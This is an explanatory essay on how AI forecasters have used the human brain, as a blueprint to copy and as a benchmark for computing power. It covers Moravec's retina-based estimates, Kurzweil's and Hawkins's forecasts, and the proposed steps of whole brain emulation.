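# The brain as a design to copy and as a measure of computation in AI forecasting

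## Two ways to use the brain in a forecast of AI

AI forecasters try to estimate when machines will be able to do the mental work that people do. No accepted theory of intelligence yields a date, so they look for something they can measure, and the human brain is an obvious candidate because it already does this work. Since the 1970s they have used the brain in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both start from facts about brain cells.

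Some forecasters have treated the brain as a blueprint. They expect engineers to build human-level AI by copying the brain's wiring or algorithms, so their dates depend on progress in neuroscience. Others have treated the brain as a benchmark for compute (computing power). They use the brain to estimate how much computation human-level ability needs, then work out when computers will supply that much. They make no claim about the AI's design. A person can hold either view and reject the other. Someone who expects AI to look nothing like a brain may still think the brain's computation is the best guide to the hardware required. Conversely, someone who thinks human-level AI requires a brain scan may regard a fast computer as useless without one.

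### What the brain proves by existing

Both arguments rest on the weaker claim that general intelligence is physically possible, because brains are physical objects and are intelligent. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this point in 1976 by comparing intelligence to flight, where "birds, bats and insects clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it." Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote him in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and add that such arguments do not show whether engineers will follow nature's path. They also do not show when engineers will succeed, just as the existence of birds did not show when people would build the first aeroplane.

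Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to show a further limit of the claim. If evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. They therefore could not tell from their own existence alone whether intelligence is easy or extremely hard to produce. Shulman and Bostrom think other evolutionary evidence rules out some of the pessimistic possibilities. They think the argument should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, though it supports nothing more specific.

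Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumes that a powerful enough computer could perform any cognitive task a brain can. He describes this assumption as widely shared, but lists dissenters such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose. He wrote the study for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

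### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain processes information largely through signals between cells called neurons. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels down a long fibre and out along its branches. Each branch ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron. When the spike arrives there, it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect differs from synapse to synapse and changes with experience. These changes are one of the main ways a brain learns.

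The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. This discrepancy hardly matters for forecasting, because it is less than a factor of two and the other quantities are much less certain. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. For the average firing rate, Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Many earlier writers assumed much higher rates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, used about 100 in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998).

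### The brain as a blueprint

"Copying the brain" can mean anything from building a close replica to building an AI that uses only a few key insights from brains and might be very unlike a human. Katja Grace (2014) describes this range in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it a continuum in the comments. Three degrees along it need separate names because they require different knowledge.

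The closest way to copy a brain is to simulate its wiring, an approach called whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines this as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The method requires a scanner with enough resolution and speed, a way to turn the images into a model, and a computer powerful enough to run the model.

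Copying the brain is attractive because nobody has to understand how it thinks, just as a clerk can photocopy a book in a language he cannot read. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that engineers need only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They argue that knowing how a piece of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is organised and responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way.

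An emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

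The difficulty is deciding which low-level facts to collect. A connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, does not show how each cell responds to its inputs. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986. But Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer models reproduce specific worm behaviours, but they say it is still an open question which biological details are necessary.

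To re-implement the brain's algorithms, engineers work out what a circuit computes and how, then write a program that uses the same method on ordinary hardware. They can ignore most of the biology, but they need the functional understanding that emulation tries to do without.

More data may not be enough to explain how the brain processes information. Carlsmith describes an experiment by the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who in 2017 applied standard methods of brain research to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a simple chip from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of the chip, which no brain researcher can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

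Artificial neural networks are the standard example of borrowing a single idea from the brain. Their designers took from biology the idea of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with learning, and left out nearly everything else. Once engineers have such an idea, they can develop it by trial and error without waiting for another discovery about the brain, so a forecast that AI will be "brain-inspired" in this sense implies no date. Such a forecast is also too weak to count as the blueprint view, and the success of a borrowed idea is poor evidence that AI must wait for neuroscience.

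So the blueprint argument properly covers emulation and the re-implementation of the brain's algorithms. In either case, AI should arrive after certain advances in brain science, so a forecaster should watch progress in microscopes, connectomes and theories of the cortex. Convincing copies of small nervous systems should come before copies of large ones, but progress in usable AI might still be sudden. Grace compares emulation to stealing a technology. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked box nearby, people could slowly improve their lockpicks for years and get no nanotechnology, then get a great deal at once.

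The clearest evidence against the blueprint forecast would be engineers building human-level AI without a scan or a theory of the brain. This would refute only the claim about timing, which is the part a forecaster needs, and copying a brain might still work. If researchers had a complete and accurate connectome but failed to reproduce the animal's behaviour from it, that would count against emulation from wiring alone, but not against the search for algorithms.

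### The brain as a compute benchmark

The benchmark is measured in FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for scientific work. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a supercomputer costing about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷. FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or how fast data moves around a machine, either of which can be the bottleneck.

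The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so it handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to represent the effect of each arrival, a rough estimate for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith checks this range with other methods and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten, as a reference unit, without claiming that this much computation reproduces a mind.

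Carlsmith explains what such a number can establish with a comparison to bridge-building. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you know of is an old one, so you count its bricks. If it has 100,000, you can be confident that 100,000 is enough, but you have not learned the minimum, because a cleverer builder might need far fewer. If the old bridge turns out to be steel, you can still try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job, but it is unclear how many bricks are "equivalent" to it. Carlsmith thinks the brain's FLOP/s "equivalent" is unclear in the same way. He asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, by whatever method.

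This is why the two uses of the brain can lead to very different hardware requirements. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's inner workings, and the computation it needs depends on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, as Carlsmith summarises them, range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants seemed to expect that the necessary level of detail would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The benchmark is based only on performance, so its estimate can be much lower.

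To turn an estimate of the brain's computation into a date, forecasters such as Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted computer power over time and marked where the curve would cross the brain's level. Both men knew that a fast computer also needs suitable software to think, and they offered further arguments about software. Moravec wrote that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". The benchmark forecast depends on that premise, or something close to it. It assumes that hardware is the main constraint, so that researchers will find the software fairly soon after hardware becomes cheap enough.

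Using the brain as a benchmark requires a rough estimate of the brain's computation, the trend in computing power and how closely software follows hardware. The forecast is that human-level AI becomes feasible around the time available computing power matches the brain's, however little anyone has learned about the cortex by then. A long period in which many researchers had more than enough computing power and made little progress would count against this approach. So would human-level AI that used a tiny fraction of the brain's estimated computation, because the estimate would have been enough computation but a poor guide to timing.

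The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is so wide that a failure could take decades to show. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 that ordinary computers take about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, the four tenfold increases needed to cross the range would take about 27 years.

### Running a system and training it

The software objection can be stated more exactly in machine learning, where engineers train most of the program instead of writing it by hand. During training, the system processes many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, after each batch. Run-time compute is what the finished system uses per second while it works, and training compute is the total used to produce it. Training compute can be far larger. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about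 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more.

For language models there are two handy approximations, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive from the structure of the network. Such a model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense network every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each one multiplies an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations:

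run-time compute per token ≈ 2 × parameters

During training the system must also work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward calculation. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Both formulas leave out some smaller costs, including one that grows with the length of text the model considers at once.

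A model with 1 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token to run, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten tokens per second. Training it on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At its theoretical maximum, the $10,000 processor mentioned above could train the model in two weeks and then produce 50,000 tokens per second.

An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s indicates what sort of machine could run a human-level system, but not whether anyone can afford to train one. To judge that, a forecaster also has to estimate how much experience the system would need, as Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, did in 2020.

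## Moravec's estimates from the retina, 1976–1998

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was writing programs that judged distance from pairs of camera images, but his computer was too slow to run them in real time. It was a PDP-10, which carried out about one million instructions per second (MIPS), the unit he later used for most of his estimates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled reasoning that if the machine could not manage this basic function in real time, the work of a whole nervous system was even further out of reach. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and the field was short of ideas. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

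### A gap of a million, 1976

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated the shortfall in two ways, starting with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images per second. Moravec took the brain's visual area to be a thousand times as thick as a layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges, which implied a thousand operations on each image, or 10,000 per second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation on an image of a million points, even with carefully hand-written code, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to 100,000, partly because a computer does not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

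Moravec's other method counted how often neurons could change state, regardless of what they computed. Forty billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, could produce 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 produced at most 10⁷. The ratio is about 4 million, which he described as "about a million". But neurons fire once a second or less on average, so this method measures what the brain could do if every neuron switched at its maximum rate.

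The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, because microprocessors were opening a mass market, and tenfold in the five years after that. In 1976 a million dollars bought a thousand microcomputers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. He thought the same sum would buy the equivalent of a million by 1986, enough to match a human. At the earlier rate, this improvement would have taken until 1991.

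McCarthy (1976) replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. He also proposed that Moravec test his solution on a single picture. By Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to process one image as thoroughly as the brain does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that he should have been able to give such a demonstration.

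The test reveals a gap in the argument, because a slow computer can still run the right program, just slowly. Moravec partly answers this in his essay by arguing that researchers discover good programs by trying many bad ones, and they can't try many if each attempt takes two days. On this view, hardware determines how fast research progresses, even though it doesn't supply the ideas.

### *Mind Children* and the year 2010

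Moravec had hoped for a national effort on the scale of the Apollo programme to connect a million microprocessors for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that and decided to set out his reasoning more rigorously in a book, *Mind Children* (1988). This time he compared the known functions of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with similar steps in computer vision. He estimated the retina's computation at 10⁹ operations per second and the whole brain's at 10¹³.

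People often remember the book as a prediction of human-level AI by 2010. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped spread that version in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he wrote an imaginary debate in which Moravec projects "strong AI" for about that year. In a comment on the debate, Paul Christiano traced the date to a sentence in the book about hardware. Moravec had written that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. A description of the book on a Social Science Research Council site gives the date for machines that match people as "within forty years", which means by 2028.

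Supercomputers passed 10¹³ FLOP/s earlier than predicted, in theoretical peak speed in 2000 and in measured speed in 2002. TOP500 regularly ranks the world's fastest computers by their speed on a standard mathematical problem. Its *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* lists Japan's Earth Simulator at 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in June 2002, almost five times the speed of the previous leader, IBM's ASCI White. ASCI White had a theoretical peak of 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s but a measured speed of only 7.2 × 10¹², according to TOP500's *November 2002* (2002), and a copy of the list at Parallel.ru dates the machine to 2000. A footnote in Yudkowsky's dialogue gives 2008, six years too late by measured speed, but his main objection, that hardware alone does not determine a date, does not depend on the year.

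Moravec's price estimate was also about right. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured the system's speed at more than 10¹³ operations per second.

### The 1998 calculation

Moravec (1998) published *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the best-known version of his estimate, ten years after *Mind Children*. He again started from the retina because its function is simple by the brain's standards and researchers can study it in living animals. Robot-vision programs also do some of the same work, so he could use them to convert an amount of nerve tissue into an equivalent number of computer instructions.

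About a million fibres leave the retina, each reporting on one small patch of the image. Moravec treated each report as the detection of an edge or a movement, repeated ten times a second. From his experience of robot vision, a program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. The retina's work therefore comes to

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

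The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain is ten times his 1988 figure, although his estimate for the retina had not changed. He later explained that he had switched from scaling by number of neurons to scaling by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The choice matters more than the tenfold difference suggests. By his 1998 figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling strictly by neuron count would have multiplied the retina estimate by 1,000 and given 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his volume-based estimate.

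Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step in the calculation. It assumes that a given volume of brain does as much useful computing as the same volume of retina. Nobody could check this in 1998, because no programs could do what the rest of the brain does. The retinal figure is better supported, but it covers only the tasks that Moravec's programs did. If the retina also does other useful work, 100 instructions per detection is too few.

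These doubts move the date relatively little, because computing power was growing exponentially. The estimate is a product of four numbers, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the total tenfold, equivalent to about 3.3 doublings of computing power (log₂ 10). Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The last column of the table starts from the 500 MIPS that he said AI programs could use in 1998.

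| Doubling time | Shift from one tenfold error | Shift if all four numbers are wrong in the same direction | Year in which 500 MIPS would grow to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 13 years | about 2016 |
| 18 months | 5 years | 20 years | about 2024 |
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 27 years | about 2033 |

The pace of hardware progress matters more than any single biological number. Lengthening the doubling time from 12 to 24 months delays the date by about 18 years, which is more than four tenfold errors in the biological numbers would delay it with a 12-month doubling time. Moravec himself forecast that 100 million MIPS would reach home computers before 2030.

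### A thousand instructions per neuron

Moravec divided his total by the brain's 100 billion neurons and got 1,000 instructions per second for each. He wrote that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His figure applied to "very efficient programs that imitate the aggregate function of thousand-neuron assemblies". Such a program has a million instructions per second for the whole assembly and can use any method that gives the right result.

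Moravec's robot-vision programs already worked this way, finding edges without modelling any of the cells that find edges in an eye. His calculation therefore uses the brain as a benchmark. Matching the brain this way would still require someone to write efficient programs for all its other functions, or to find a way for computers to learn them.

Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total. This gave the brain one megabyte for each MIPS, the same ratio he found in ordinary computers, and he took the match as a sign that his estimates of memory and computing speed agreed. But one byte per synapse was a guess ("lets say one byte's worth").

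### Evidence from chess and from slow computers

Moravec also checked his figure against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on general-purpose computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, roughly 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the retinal calculation.

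The check gives Moravec's estimate little support, because nobody had measured what fraction of a brain is useful for chess. If his estimate had been 10¹³, Deep Blue would have had about a third of the brain's power, and if it had been 10¹⁵, about 1/300. He could have called either fraction plausible.

The result also depends on the software. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a version of the modern program Stockfish, and estimated that modern algorithms could have won the title with about 50 times less computation. A similar saving for Deep Blue would turn 1/30 into 1/1,500. The computing power a machine has when it first matches a person therefore depends on the programmers' skill as well as the difficulty of the task.

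Moravec's historical argument is better. Many AI researchers dismissed his dates because machines had barely reached the level of insects after half a century of work. He replied that most of them had been using the same amount of computing power, about 1 MIPS, for thirty years. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI budgets shrank as fast as computer prices. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade.

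After 1990 researchers' machines got faster, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years programs became able to read unusual typefaces and recognise continuous speech, and robots drove long distances on roads. According to Moravec, 1 MIPS was enough for a computer vision program to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track complex grey patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

Chess serves as a rough control for the effect of computing power on AI progress. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines since 1960, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI stagnated. This is what one would expect if lack of computing power had held the other programs back. But chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers, and its rules are much simpler than those of an office or a street. The steady improvement also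 doesn't show that progress would continue all the way to human ability.

In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that if his assumption was mistaken, robots would still lack some human or animal skills even after computers had enough power to match the whole brain. Researchers would then have to find the ability that brains have and computers lack.

### Learning in place of hand-coding

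Fast enough computers would still need software, and Moravec expected programs to learn most of it. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best results came from efficient programs that people had crafted by hand. By 100 MIPS, programs evaluated so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers, that automatic learning set those numbers better than programmers could. Early programs for reading print had used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while the latest ones learned everything from examples. The speech recogniser Sphinx II learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings of volunteers.

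Moravec saw the same pattern in biology. An insect's genome holds enough information to specify the connections of each of its hundred thousand neurons. The human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, which is too few to specify each neuron's connections. He inferred that the human brain starts out as largely regular structures, which learning then shapes.

Engineers can copy what a robot has learned, which gives it an advantage over an animal. Moravec imagined a large computer at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would process the training examples once. The manufacturer would then copy the resulting program into any number of cheaper machines. Moravec was describing the distinction between training compute and run-time compute about two decades before it became central to AI forecasting.

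But Moravec did not use it to work out a date. His 100 million MIPS is the speed needed to run a human-level robot, and he never estimated the total computation needed to train one. His numbers allow a rough guess. A factory computer 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's would perform 10¹⁷ instructions per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. Such a machine would become affordable years after the robot's own computer, unless the manufacturer was willing to spend far more on it.

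### The dates after 1998

Grace (2015) reported that by 2009 Moravec had lengthened his forecast to "20 or 30 years", apparently because computer costs had stopped falling so quickly after 1990. The phrase comes from a later edition of his 1999 Scientific American article, *Rise of the Robots*. That edition describes the computers of 2008. The original said "30 or 40 years". Counting from 1999, the original gives 2029 to 2039, and counting from 2008, the later edition gives 2028 to 2038, so the forecast hardly changed. Moravec had lengthened it earlier, between his 1998 essay, which said "before 2030", and the 1999 article. Both editions of the article expect a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

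The remark about costs also appears in both editions and concerns the computers that researchers put in robots. Before 1990, researchers used progress in electronics to buy smaller and cheaper machines of the same power. After 1990, they kept the price about the same and bought more power. In his account, computing per dollar improved in both periods.

But his examples suggest a slower pace. The 1999 edition mentions a $1,600 Apple laptop with more than 500 MIPS, and the 2008 edition a $1,099 one with about 10,000. Computing power per dollar therefore grew roughly 29-fold in nine years, doubling every 22 months. Two laptops are not much evidence, but the result fits his revised dates. A typical PC in 2008 still had only one ten-thousandth of the computing power he estimated for the brain, and closing that gap at the same rate would take about 25 years.

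### The hardware forecast against the hardware

Comparing Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS with later computers requires converting it to FLOP/s. Grace used a formula from Sandberg and Bostrom, based on how the two measures relate in real computers, and got about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That much computing cost about $3 an hour in 2015. She wrote that if Moravec's estimate was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". She estimated that equivalent hardware had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009.

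Part of the mismatch comes from a disagreement about price. Moravec thought human-level machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000, and he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. Grace expected someone to build such an AI once the hardware cost $1 million, because a machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about that much. Her threshold brings the date forward by a little more than a decade. Moravec's own account of learning favours her view, because if engineers can copy a trained program into any number of machines, the first one is worth far more than one person's labour.

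His forecast for home computers did well on speed and price. The $10,000 processor that Carlsmith described in 2020 could already perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $1,999 and with a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If Grace's conversion is right, a third of that speed would be enough to meet his forecast.

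The comparison somewhat overstates the card's power. A computer instruction may fetch a number from memory or determine which instruction runs next, whereas a FLOP is only arithmetic. A graphics card also approaches its peak only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Moravec made a similar distinction when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

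Moravec estimated that a human-level computer would need 100 million megabytes of memory, and he expected memory to keep pace with speed, as it always had. The RTX 5090 has only 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less.

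## Plans to build AI by copying the brain, 1999–2012

Moravec expected computers to learn most of their software, but many other forecasters of the time expected it to come from neuroscience. Programmers had worked on AI for half a century, yet any three-year-old was still far better at language than a computer. Brains were the only things known to have general intelligence, and researchers were collecting data about them faster every year. Forecasters could also measure some of the progress toward copying a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that emulation appeared to have a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success".

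### Kurzweil's dates for hardware and software

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this period in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used the brain as a benchmark for hardware and as a blueprint for software. Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind his 1999 hardware figure, which multiply to

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

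The last factor is high. If each connection needed one calculation per spike, the firing rates Carlsmith later used (0.1 to 1 spike per second) would give a total of only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

Ray Kurzweil put the brain's computation at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second in *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level by the end of the 2000s and $1,000 of hardware to reach it by 2020. The first date was about right, because the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. The second was too early. Nvidia's RTX 5090, launched in 2025, peaks at about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, half the bottom of his range.

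Kurzweil said in the same interview that without the right software these machines would just be "very fast calculators". He expected researchers to find the software by reverse-engineering the brain, which meant studying its several hundred regions and working out the principles of human intelligence. In another interview, Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, he said that data about the brain were doubling every year and that scientists could turn data from a region into a mathematical model "rather rapidly". He thought the late 2020s was a conservative estimate for accurate simulations of all the regions. When O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil replied that he had "consistently said 2029".

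His date of 2029 depends on when the brain's regions are modelled, not on his famous hardware calculation. On his schedule, a supercomputer would have enough power about twenty years before 2029, and a cheap computer nine years before. Supercomputers were becoming ten times faster every 3.7 years, so the hardware would still arrive in time even if the brain needed ten times the computation he estimated. But a ten-year delay in modelling the brain's regions would move the forecast to 2039, unless engineers found the software somewhere else.

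The step from data to models is the weak one. Kurzweil compared brain research with the project to read the human genome, which started slowly and sped up as the technology improved. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) accepted the comparison and predicted that reverse-engineering would eventually succeed. But the genome has a known length, so researchers could always tell how much was left to read, whereas nobody knew how much data it would take to explain a brain region. Jonas and Kording later used the methods of neuroscience to study the 6502 microprocessor, which is much simpler than a brain, and could not explain how it worked even with complete data.

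Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design could not be very complicated, because the genome that specifies it holds so little information. Moravec had taken the same fact to mean that learning must supply most of the detail. The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2010 that a short genome doesn't show that the brain is easy to reverse-engineer, because the genome doesn't describe a finished brain. The brain grows through interactions among proteins, cells and their surroundings, and a scientist would have to understand those interactions to get from the genome to a working brain.

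Critics said that hardware was improving exponentially while software was "stuck in the mud". *Responses to contrarianism in AI* gives the standard reply that software was improving too, though with a longer doubling time, and that reverse-engineering the brain provided "an effective game plan" for the rest. This reply makes it even clearer that the forecast depends on neuroscience.

### Hawkins and the cortex's algorithm

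Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, thought one discovery about the brain might be enough to build AI. In 1980 he wrote to Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, proposing a research group to find out how the brain works. Intel's chief scientist, Ted Hoff, turned him down because he thought nobody would work this out in the foreseeable future. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins and Blakeslee conceded that Hoff had been right about the timing. By then Hawkins had founded a research centre, the Redwood Neuroscience Institute. In March 2005 he started the company Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to turn his theory into software, according to tianpan.co's *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026).

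Hawkins's theory is about the neocortex, the part of the cortex he considered the seat of intelligence. Because its structure is so regular, he inferred that the areas for vision, hearing, touch and language all work on the same principles. In his account, the neocortex stores experiences in a hierarchy of areas, uses them as a model of the world and constantly predicts what will happen next. If he was right, engineers needed to find only one algorithm, whereas Kurzweil expected them to model several hundred regions. Hawkins could therefore describe the missing knowledge as "a few critical insights" even though neuroscientists had no accepted theory of the brain as a whole.

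Hawkins and Blakeslee state the blueprint view plainly when they write that engineers could build intelligent machines after they understood the neocortex, "but not before". They reject the idea, close to Moravec's position, that AI needed only faster computers. They also predict that simple neural networks will do no better than ordinary programs until their designers understand what the brain does. The results of deep learning after 2012 were a test of both claims.

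Hawkins's reasons for believing that brains differ fundamentally from computers were weaker than his confidence suggests. He pointed out that brains teach themselves, tolerate faults and have no central controller, whereas computers follow programs, fail after small errors and have a central processor. But a computer can follow a program that learns, as Moravec's example of the speech recogniser Sphinx II had shown. Hawkins admitted that his belief was an intuition he could not prove.

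Hawkins also argued that the ability to predict, rather than intelligent behaviour, is central to intelligence, so a machine could do everything a person does and still not be intelligent. This may be a reasonable definition, but it is little help in forecasting when machines will be able to do certain work. On that question, he said only that the abilities of intelligent machines would develop rapidly "over the next few decades".

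### The steps of an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom wrote after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, explains how engineers might copy a human brain without a theory like Hawkins's.

Researchers would first preserve the brain soon after death, by freezing it or treating it with chemicals, and cut it into pieces thin enough to scan. This would destroy the original. It would also stop all electrical activity, so the copy would probably not remember the period just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom did not think more than that would be lost, because people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had temporarily stopped.

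The next step is to scan the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's consensus was that a scanner would have to distinguish points 5 nanometres apart within slices 50 nanometres thick. In 2008 only electron microscopes could show synaptic connections in that much detail. A faster machine, which shaved tissue with a diamond knife and photographed it through a light microscope, could have scanned a mouse brain in a hundred hours, but its resolution was only about 300 nanometres.

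Software would then trace the wiring by correcting distorted images, filling in missing ones, following every fibre from slice to slice and marking each synapse. Tracing would also shrink the data. A full set of electron-microscope images of a human brain would take up about a billion terabytes, while a model of its neurons and connections would need about 8,000 terabytes.

The model still needs parameters, such as the strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Electron microscopes show shapes well but don't show much chemistry, and the roadmap leaves open how much of a synapse's function researchers can infer from its shape. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing this by scanning a circuit whose function was already known and seeing whether researchers could recover that function from the images.

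Finally, a computer would run the model, using rules to update each part many times a second. The simulated brain would also need a simulated body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation develop mental and perceptual problems within days. Simulating these would take little extra computing power. Engineers would practise on a worm, then on insects or snails, mice and larger mammals before attempting a human. They could train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the copy remembered the training.

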